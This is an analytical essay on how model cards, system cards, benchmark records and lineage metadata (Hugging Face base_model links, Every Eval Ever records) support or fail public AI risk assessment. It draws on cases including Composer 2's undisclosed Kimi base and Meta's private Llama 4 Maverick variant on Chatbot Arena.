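# Provenance and lineage records for AI model cards, system cards and benchmark results in public risk assessment

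## What the records are and what an outsider needs from them

A public risk assessment of an AI system is a published judgement about how much harm the system could do. Developers publish assessments of their own models, and governments, independent researchers and civil society groups publish assessments too. Most assessors never see the training or the tests, so they work from records, which are documents and data files that describe a model, the tests run on it and the results. If a record names the wrong model or omits a test's settings, every assessment that relies on it has the same fault.

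### Four kinds of record

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained model, covering its intended uses, test results and known limits. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which a mostly Google-based team presented at a conference in January 2019. They proposed a record of one to two pages in nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version and type of model, and "intended use" includes uses that the developer rules out. "Factors" lists the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary, and "metrics" gives the measures and the reasons for choosing them. The other sections cover evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses (the results split by factor), ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company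 might have to keep its training data private, but in that case asked for basic facts about the data's make-up.

They worried most about uneven performance. Their sample card for a smile detector shows that an unusually large share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. A second sample card compares versions 1 and 5 of a filter for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 was much more even, so someone who knew only the product's name could not have told which behaviour to expect.

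A system card describes a model as deployed, together with the filters, policies and other software around it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, Meta, 2022) proposed the format because a content feed may combine several models with ordinary code and human reviewers, and a card for a single model doesn't show how these parts interact. The proposed card opened with a diagram of the components, linked to a model card for each, and walked the reader through one example input. The pilot covered the ranking of Instagram's feed, according to Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*.

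OpenAI then used the name for a rather different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, mainly describes the dangers that the company and more than 50 outside experts looked for, and countermeasures including usage policies, access controls and monitoring. OpenAI had already published a system card for the image generator DALL·E 2, which is linked in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. System cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers also use different names for similar documents. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, count Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as an equivalent, and Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, points out that Google DeepMind's "model cards" contain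 much of what its rivals put in system cards.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark record stores one result with the model version, settings, scoring rule and evaluator behind it. Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues built an early shared store, the website OpenML, because machine-learning papers printed only summary tables, and missing code and data often made it impossible to rerun the experiments (*OpenML*, 2014). The site links each run to its dataset, task, software and settings, so *OpenML* (2017), a paper on the site's companion software, describes the runs as fully reproducible. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a recent counterpart for language models. Their format has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model and how the score works, and it separates the developer's own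 (first-party) results from independent (third-party) ones.

Compute records are evidence of what computation someone ran, on what hardware and in what amount. Their closest predecessors are the execution traces that scientific workflow programs such as Taverna and Pegasus save automatically. *Workflow Cards* (2026) argues that model cards describe finished objects and omit the runs that produced and tested them. It proposes condensing an execution trace into a readable page that lists the exact code version, the hardware, the start and end times and the resources used. To test this, the researchers simulated five projects that adapt an existing model and had a language model answer 33 questions about each from the available cards. The answers averaged 0.611 out of 1 with all the cards and 0.265 without the workflow card. Some of that drop follows from the study's design, since 13 of the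 questions concern the workflow and another language model invented the workflow details. Still, the nine sections of the original model card have no place for a run's start time or the machine it ran on. Some newer compute records also include an attestation, which is a signed statement about the software loaded on the hardware, usually issued by the hardware itself.

### Provenance and lineage

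Suppose model M, version 3, scored 71% on benchmark B in a test that lab L ran on 14 March 2026. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a vocabulary for describing the history of such a result. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

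In the example, the file of M's weights (the numbers learned in training), B's questions, the log of M's answers and the 71% score are all entities. The test is an activity that *used* the weights and the questions and *generated* the log. Scoring is another activity, which used the log and generated the 71%. Lab L is the agent. W3C calls L's link to the test *association* and its link to the score *attribution*. If L had hired a contractor to run the test, that would be *delegation*, and L would keep part of the responsibility.

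*Derivation* links an entity to an earlier one it came from. The 71% derives from the log, and the log derives from the weights and the questions. The weights of version 3 may derive from those of version 2, and those from a body of training data. This chain is the result's lineage. Provenance is broader because it also includes who did each step and when.

W3C warns that use does not imply derivation, a distinction that is important for tracing model lineage. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, if L's training run loaded model K only to compare scores, M does not descend from K, even though an automatic log of opened files would list K. Someone has to judge which inputs shaped the output, and the standard does not specify how.

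One object can also count as several entities in this vocabulary. W3C's example is a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge. Likewise, M with a filter that blocks questions about biology and M without the filter are two entities that share one set of weights. Their scores on B could differ widely. W3C also distinguishes a *plan*, the steps an agent meant to follow, from the activity that took place. For a test of a model, the plan is the written protocol.

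### Hashes and signatures

L could attach the label "Version 3" to any file. A hash ties the label to one specific file. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. For hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If L publishes the hash of M's weights, an outsider who later downloads the weights can check that they are the ones L named.

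A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. L keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. L computes the signature from the secret key and the record's hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want hashes or signatures at several points in the training-data supply chain so that an auditor can detect tampering.

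Neither a signature nor a hash guarantees that a statement is true. If an engineer at L tested version 2 by mistake and wrote "version 3", the signature on the record would still be valid. And if L keeps the weights private, nobody outside can recompute their hash, so the published hash is more of a commitment that an inspector with access to the weights could later hold L to.

### Four questions

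Someone outside L who wants to rely on the 71% has four things to find out:

- **Identity:** which model did L test?
- **Process:** what did L run?
- **Repeatability:** can someone else run it again?
- **Meaning:** what does the result show about risk?

Even long, careful documents can contain mistakes about which model they are describing. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation credited to that model that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a harder case, because the two share one set of weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general release and has extra safeguards. When those safeguards detect a request about cyberattacks, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic accordingly reports that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A reader who treated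 Fable 5's cyber score as a measurement of the new weights would badly underrate them. Anthropic does state which configuration it tested in each case, and that it used the model's final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

The same card also described a change in how Anthropic graded a benchmark called BenchCAD, but Anthropic had not yet made that change when it produced the published scores. It corrected the description on 25 June 2026, sixteen days after publication. In W3C's terms, the card described one plan, while the activity that produced the scores followed another. Anthropic found the error itself, but an outsider with only the card could hardly have done so, because finding it takes the grading code or the run log (the saved prompts, outputs and settings of the test).

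Repeating a benchmark result depends on access as much as on documentation. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on configurations that the company does not offer to the public. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. When the review came out, outsiders could not repeat any of the results, because Anthropic had temporarily shut down both models for all users after a US export-control directive.

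Suppose that L does everything well. B consists of 400 multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, and M answered 284 of them (71%) correctly. L publishes the weights with their hash, the questions, the prompts, the settings, the scoring code and the full log, and signs all of it. An outsider downloads the weights, confirms the hash, rescores the log and gets 284 again. This establishes identity and process about as well as a record can. L's log might still not be a true log of that model, and a rerun tests this. M picks its answers with some randomness, so the rerun may not give exactly 71%. If M's long-run average is 71% and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of a rerun's score is at most √(0.71 × 0.29 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. A rerun score of 69% would therefore fit the record, while 55% would mean that something in the record is wrong or missing.

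Even with all these records, the outsider still does not know whether M is dangerous. The 71% could be well above or well below what trained biologists score, and M may have seen the questions during training. Even if the score reflects real knowledge, it does not show whether a person with M could do anything harmful that they could not do with a textbook, and B never tested people in a laboratory. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a July 2026 commentary from The AI Research Center, makes the general point that reproducibility is no proof "that the procedure asked the right question". Further experiments could reduce this uncertainty, but somebody still has to argue from scores to harm, and reasonable people will do so differently.

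Anthropic and Simula have drawn different conclusions from the same card. In its summary, Anthropic highlights that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on one outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Simula concluded that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking such attacks, and that Anthropic had put declines in safety under a reassuring headline. Both can be right about the numbers, since the card includes several prompt-injection tests. A fuller log of each test would not settle which one should weigh most in a judgement of risk, because that depends on how the results are interpreted. Developers sometimes also revise what they say about the meaning of their own results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its caution that an absence of observed failures in its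 alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Disclosure, audit and certification

Disclosure means that the developer, L, publishes what it knows, or what it chooses to share, about M. It may do so voluntarily or partly because the law requires it, as now happens in California and the European Union. All four kinds of record are disclosures when they come from the developer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading cards. They named third-party auditing as a separate tool.

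In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks the developer's claims against the evidence and reports the result. Auditing firms, research groups and government institutes can all do this, given access. Much outside scrutiny falls somewhat short of an audit. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes test results from the UK's AI Security Institute and from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, but Anthropic wrote the card. Simula wrote its own report, but worked from published documents and didn't test the models.

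Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. The certificate covers only what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare with system cards, concerns how an organisation manages its AI work. A certification body could find that L's procedures meet this standard without examining the 71%.

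Disclosures also use the language of certification, which can confuse readers. Procope and colleagues describe IBM's FactSheets as meant to serve as "declarations of conformity" for AI services, but the supplier makes the declaration. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) builds on Mitchell's sections and matches the contents of its cards to requirements in the EU's AI rules, but a developer who fills in such a card has only prepared material for a certifier. Samadi cites a proposal by Gursoy and Kakadiaris in which "system card" instead means the scorecard from a formal audit, so a reader has to check who wrote a card before deciding how far to trust it.

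## Which model is it? Family trees on Hugging Face and the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Many developers adapt existing models, so an outsider who wants to know which model a lab tested often has to find out where that model came from. An adapted model can inherit flaws from the original. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, quote a developer's warning in a model card that the model may share the biases of BERT, an older language model that the developer had trained further. A reader who didn't know the model was based on BERT would not know to look for those biases.

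### How a card records its model's parent

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. Each model has a repository, a folder with its own page, and the model card is a text file in that folder. The card opens with a block of fields for software to read, including `base_model`, which identifies the model's parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader enters the parent's identifier, such as "HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta" (an account name and a model name), and the site displays the parent on the child's page.

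The field covers four relations. A fine-tune is the parent after further training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads alongside the unchanged parent. A quantization stores the parent's weights less precisely, so the model needs less memory. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, and its card lists them all. In *Add base_model*, a discussion thread on the site, a participant who speaks for the platform explains that the platform chose to use one field for all the relations and lets software detect which one applies. Uploaders can also state the relation in a second field.

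Anyone can reconstruct a family tree by following these links from child to parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did this for a snapshot of all 1.86 million models then on the site. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, is the root of a tree of 147 models. Its 18 children are 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, but the tree still spans five generations. Some chains elsewhere on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

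### What the cards contain

In an early large survey, Liang and colleagues found 74,970 model repositories on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. A keyword search of the cards found that about 74% had something on training, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. The search didn't measure the quality of the sections, and software had written some of them. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched the template of an automatic model-building tool.

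Writing a decent card does not take long. As an experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each.

In the 2025 snapshot, 67% of models had a card, and almost every model with a declared relative had one. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was, on average, roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated.

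A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), gives a more favourable picture of technical documentation. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it graded, over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed uses that the developer considered out of scope, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. These figures do not show progress since 2022, because the two studies chose and graded their cards differently.

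### Why declared descent is unreliable

The simplest problem is that uploaders leave the base model field empty. A Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed adding the missing link to the cards of an IBM model (*add base model metadata*) and an Nvidia model (*Add base model metadata*), and both projects accepted the change. If large companies forget the field, smaller uploaders presumably do too. Laufer and colleagues could count only declared relations, so their trees are a lower bound on the real ones. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the site, trained annotators determined whether a model derived from another, with instructions to consult papers and code repositories when necessary. The study estimates that 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations from the original.

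Comparing metadata is a poor way to find a model's missing parent. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent usually have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Fine-tuners tend to make similar changes, such as listing only English where the parent listed many languages.

Conditions and warnings also get lost between parent and child models. In 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. Children of Gemma models that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Laufer and colleagues say that such changes might breach the parent's licence, but they did not check individual cases. They also measured the length of cards, not the loss of particular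 warnings. A short card does little harm if it links to a complete card for an earlier model.

Even a correct link may point to the wrong weights, because the field holds a repository's name rather than a hash of its files. The owner can replace the files and keep the name. If the owner does this in June, a model derived from the January files will appear to descend from the June ones. Hugging Face's `new_version` field directs readers from an old model to its successor, but it helps only if the developer puts the successor in a separate repository and fills in the field. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized copies in a separate repository, link them to the original and document any differences in performance. Without that documentation, a test of the original is weak evidence about the copy.

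### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Models that a company offers only through its own product have no repository to inspect. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that it scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, against 44.2 for the previous version and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Users then spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users pressed Cursor for an explanation, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

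Cursor's Lee Robinson added that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. eWeek applies this figure to all of the model's compute, while The Decoder applies it to pretraining, the long first phase of training. Either way, the figure is a poor measure of what the model inherited, because a model could keep a dangerous skill, or a tendency to refuse certain questions, through extensive later training. Only tests of both models would show whether it did.

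Cursor later published its method. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company took Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large amount of code, and then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a simulated version of its product. It used the same method for Composer 2.5, but has not disclosed the additional training data. Assessors can now look up tests of Kimi K2.5, which they could not have known to do from the launch announcement alone.

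### Testing for descent, and signing models

The users who caught Cursor relied on a stray name, but statistical tests can look for a parent model without one. If both sets of weights are public, the tester can compare where similar units sit in each network. Each layer of a neural network contains many interchangeable units, and reordering them together with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks that began from separate random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves most units where they were.

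The tester measures how similar the units in matching positions are, then repeats the measurement after each of, say, 999 random shuffles of one network's units. If the two models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely than any shuffle to give the highest similarity, so the chance that it beats all 999 is 1 in 1,000. This is the test's false-positive rate. The rate of missed descendants can't be calculated this way, because it depends on how heavily the developer retrained the child. A developer who wanted to hide the parent could also shuffle the units before release, and the tester would first have to work out which units correspond.

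With a closed model like Composer 2, a tester sees only the outputs. The tester can send the same prompts to the suspected child and parent, count how often they continue with the same word, and compare this with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. The test's false positive and false negative rates have to be estimated on models whose parents are known, and they may not hold for a new kind of model. Models can also agree because their developers used similar training data, or because one was trained on the other's answers.

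These tests are much better at checking a suspected relative than at finding an unknown one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, comparing one model with all 1.86 million on Hugging Face would produce about 18,600 false matches. A match also does not show which model came first, so the tester needs reliable dates.

Model signing helps detect replaced files, but it does not reveal a model's parent. The developer signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, so if the model is quietly replaced under the same name, the new files will not match the old signature. The developer could add the hash of the parent's weights to the list, which would identify the exact file claimed as the parent but would not prove the claim. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 and left Kimi out. Signed records of each training step can make such an omission harder.

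### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 the same product name covered two models with very different results. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

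1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points thus means that A wins about 64% of the time. A lead of 17 points means about 52%.

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4, reproduced in the programmer Willison's *llama 4*, said that Maverick had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says users were puzzled because the Maverick they could use did not seem better than models ranked below it.

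The voters had judged a different model from the one Meta offered for download. AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* identifies it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, an unreleased version tuned for chat. When Arena tested the downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that the gaps between scores were often marginal, and that some old models ranked above Anthropic's widely used ones.

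Arena's operators responded on 8 April with a statement, which Willison (2025) quotes. They released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, promised to add the public version, apologised and changed their policies. They wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. Meta had not hidden the variant completely, since the word "experimental" was in both the announcement and the model's full name. But the announcement presented the score as a merit of Maverick, and readers could tell that it belonged to a different version only by noticing that word. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher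 like me what to do*.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The ranked Maverick was one of many models Meta entered. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard, all in the month before the Llama 4 launch. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

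Their main objection is that a company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Even if N variants are equally good, their scores will differ by chance because the number of votes is limited. The highest score will on average exceed the variants' true quality, and the excess grows with N.

To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models placed between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models placed between them.

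LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators point out that the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, and they are right that the gap between them is ordinary noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this noise when it keeps only its best score. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

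More votes reduce the error. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena fairly objects that these figures follow from a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. It also denies secret favouritism, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine.

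LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect, but its argument assumes that the company releases the variant it tested, which did not happen with Llama 4. LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model the company releases. Willison found this unsatisfying because the discarded scores stay hidden, and they would help the public judge how well a company is doing. Readers would interpret one good score differently if they knew that 26 others existed.

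The rules are now stricter. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) explicitly allowed every developer to test several variants. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score is labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes are in. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could recompute it. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still limits the leaderboard to generally available models. If a model appears on the site shortly before its public release, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires the developer to confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested.

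That requirement addresses the Maverick problem, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account whenever the weights stay on the developer's servers. With open weights, outsiders who knew the settings could at least run the released files and compare the answers with those that voters saw.

### What developers withhold about data and compute

A model's lineage also includes the data and computation that went into it, and large developers have become quite secretive about both. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator it adequately disclosed to the public. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney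 scored 14.

The 17-point fall can't be attributed to declining openness alone, because the indicators and the group of companies also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered and only 9 are unchanged. Some are deliberately harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague list of its model's capabilities, but now has to name those it specifically trained for. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were included for the first time. Only 7 companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Wan and colleagues compiled the other six from public sources, and note that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

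Some of the decline is nevertheless real. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train its model, but it gave no figure for the 2025 edition. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, although an unknown part of those drops is due to the new indicators.

In 2025, companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight earned none. The average for computation was 26%. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used, and the models that used the most, according to outside estimates, had the least disclosure. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot rule out, for any of the 13, that a high benchmark score partly reflects memorization.

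One indicator measures whether a company discloses the models its own model is derived from, including any "teacher" model whose outputs it was trained on. Seven of the 13 companies do. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, publish no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so developers who build on their models are unsure whether they are using the right version.

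## A hundred thousand benchmark results in one format: Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards

A benchmark score depends on the test software as well as on the model. In 2023, visitors to a leaderboard on Hugging Face noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. According to *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff ran the questions through three programs to find out why. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, and 63.6% with the code from MMLU's own developers, but only 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, the program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI that the leaderboard used.

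The three programs worded the prompt slightly differently and had different rules for what counted as the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the answer. HELM took the most probable of all possible next words, so a model got no credit if "Zygote" was more probable than any of the four letters, even if the correct letter was the most probable of the four. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text that follows it.

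No fixed correction converts one kind of score into another. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under the Harness than under HELM, while the much weaker GPT-NeoX-20B scored almost 8 points higher, rising from 25.6% (about what guessing would give) to 33.3%. Falcon-40B was behind LLaMA 65B under HELM but ahead of it under the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote the Harness's version of MMLU to match the original, so a useful record of a score has to include the software's name and version.

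### The five blocks of an Every Eval Ever record

Every Eval Ever, the shared format from Batzner and colleagues, keeps LLaMA's two scores as separate records, each listing the test software used. A record describes one test run in five blocks. The first identifies who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. The second names the model and shows whether the tester used it through a company's online service or with software on their own machine. The third holds settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

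The fourth block contains the scores and the information needed to interpret them. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxicity and poor if it is the share of programming tasks solved. Even a metric's name can be ambiguous. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is exp(L/N), where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count N in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

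The fifth block is an optional file with every question, answer and score. For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, it can also hold each tool call.

The standard fields identify a model by name, not by a hash of its weights, so a record would distinguish the experimental Llama 4 variant from the public one only if the contributor copied the full name.

Contributors often don't know every setting. When they don't, the record omits the field and marks it as absent, and the software does not fill in a default. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, blanks are allowed so that valuable data stays in the collection. If someone submitted a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the test software, an automatic checker would issue a warning and accept the record, and analysts could exclude it later. The checker examines only the form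 of a record, so it can find a missing field or a likely duplicate but can't verify that a score is correct.

Nobody may edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, because an edit would undermine earlier analyses that used it. To correct a mistake, the contributor adds a new record, and each of the two records carries a note pointing to the other. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a short reason. If someone disputes a result, for example if an agent's developer complains that a leaderboard used outdated software, the maintainers plan to mark the record as disputed and invite a new run, without ruling on which result was correct. No such dispute had come up when Batzner and colleagues wrote the paper, so this plan was untested.

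### What the database held in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests would cost about $220,000 at mid-range prices, excluding the extra expense of agents.

About 71% of the runs came from a single source, alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The number of distinct models must be lower than 22,235, because the list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another entry is "Human".

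The records of test settings are also very incomplete. For more than 98% of runs, the database does not show which service or platform the tester used to reach the model. When each of the 31 formats is weighted equally, an average of 27% of runs include this information, so a few small sources document it well and the large ones hardly at all.

The question-by-question files are rarer but much more informative. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small models and compared each answer's score with the one HELM had published. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved a benchmark about matching product listings. Both runs had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of a common data-processing library had reordered the rows before the program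 drew its sample. Anyone who compared the results by question number would have paired unrelated questions without noticing. Comparing hashes of the question text revealed the problem.

In another case, HELM's published answers for the model Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but every answer began with a line break, which the program treated as the end of the answer. The empty answers were visible in the shared format, but the researchers had to go back to HELM's own files to find the cause.

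On a third benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched for each model, which looks like a fault but probably isn't one. The test lets the model answer with some randomness. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 50% for p = 0.5 and about 92% for p = 0.04 or p = 0.96. Imperfect agreement is therefore normal in such a test, so an outsider needs to know the temperature before treating a mismatch as an error. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that nobody can assess what a benchmark measures without the individual answers. Its archive, OpenEval, holds 10 million of them.

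### How Evaluation Cards join the data

Policy advisers probably won't work with such records directly, though researchers can. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that presents the records to both groups. Like Every Eval Ever, the site is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. It combines run data from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions and with facts about models, such as release dates and sizes, from two public catalogues.

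The descriptions follow BenchmarkCards, a format that covers a benchmark's purpose, construction, scoring and limitations. A program called Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write them from papers and Hugging Face pages, then checks their statements for accuracy. It does not check whether they omit anything important.

To join the three sources, the site has to recognise, for example, that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. Its matching program first looks for the exact spelling, then ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes certain common endings. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 names of each kind by hand, and the program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They had tuned it on the same database, so it may do worse on new data.

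Errors in more than a fifth of benchmark names are a serious weakness for a site that compares scores. The last matching step also merges quantized copies of a model with the model itself. The site keeps each original name in the record, so a careful reader can still tell them apart.

### Tracing one score for GPT-5

Most tables reduce a result to a model, a benchmark and a number, as in "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH". Reuel and colleagues trace this claim through five levels:

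- **Family:** MATH, a group of related mathematics benchmarks.
- **Composite:** the collection of 15 benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.
- **Benchmark:** MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.
- **Split:** the part of the benchmark labelled "advanced-math".
- **Metric:** accuracy, the share of correct answers.

The 0.994 score is one company's result on a selection of MATH problems, so it is not directly comparable to another model's score on the full benchmark.

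None of the path's five levels covers the model's settings. Elsewhere in the same paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%, not 99.4%. The paper does not explain the difference, but it might arise because the site averages results when one organisation reports several set-ups, before comparing organisations. Half a point is only two or three problems out of 500. The website LLM Stats has a much lower score for GPT-5 on the same benchmark, 84.7%.

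### The four signals

The site calculates four signals to help readers judge a score. It attaches most of them to a "triple", the combination of a model, a path to a benchmark and a metric.

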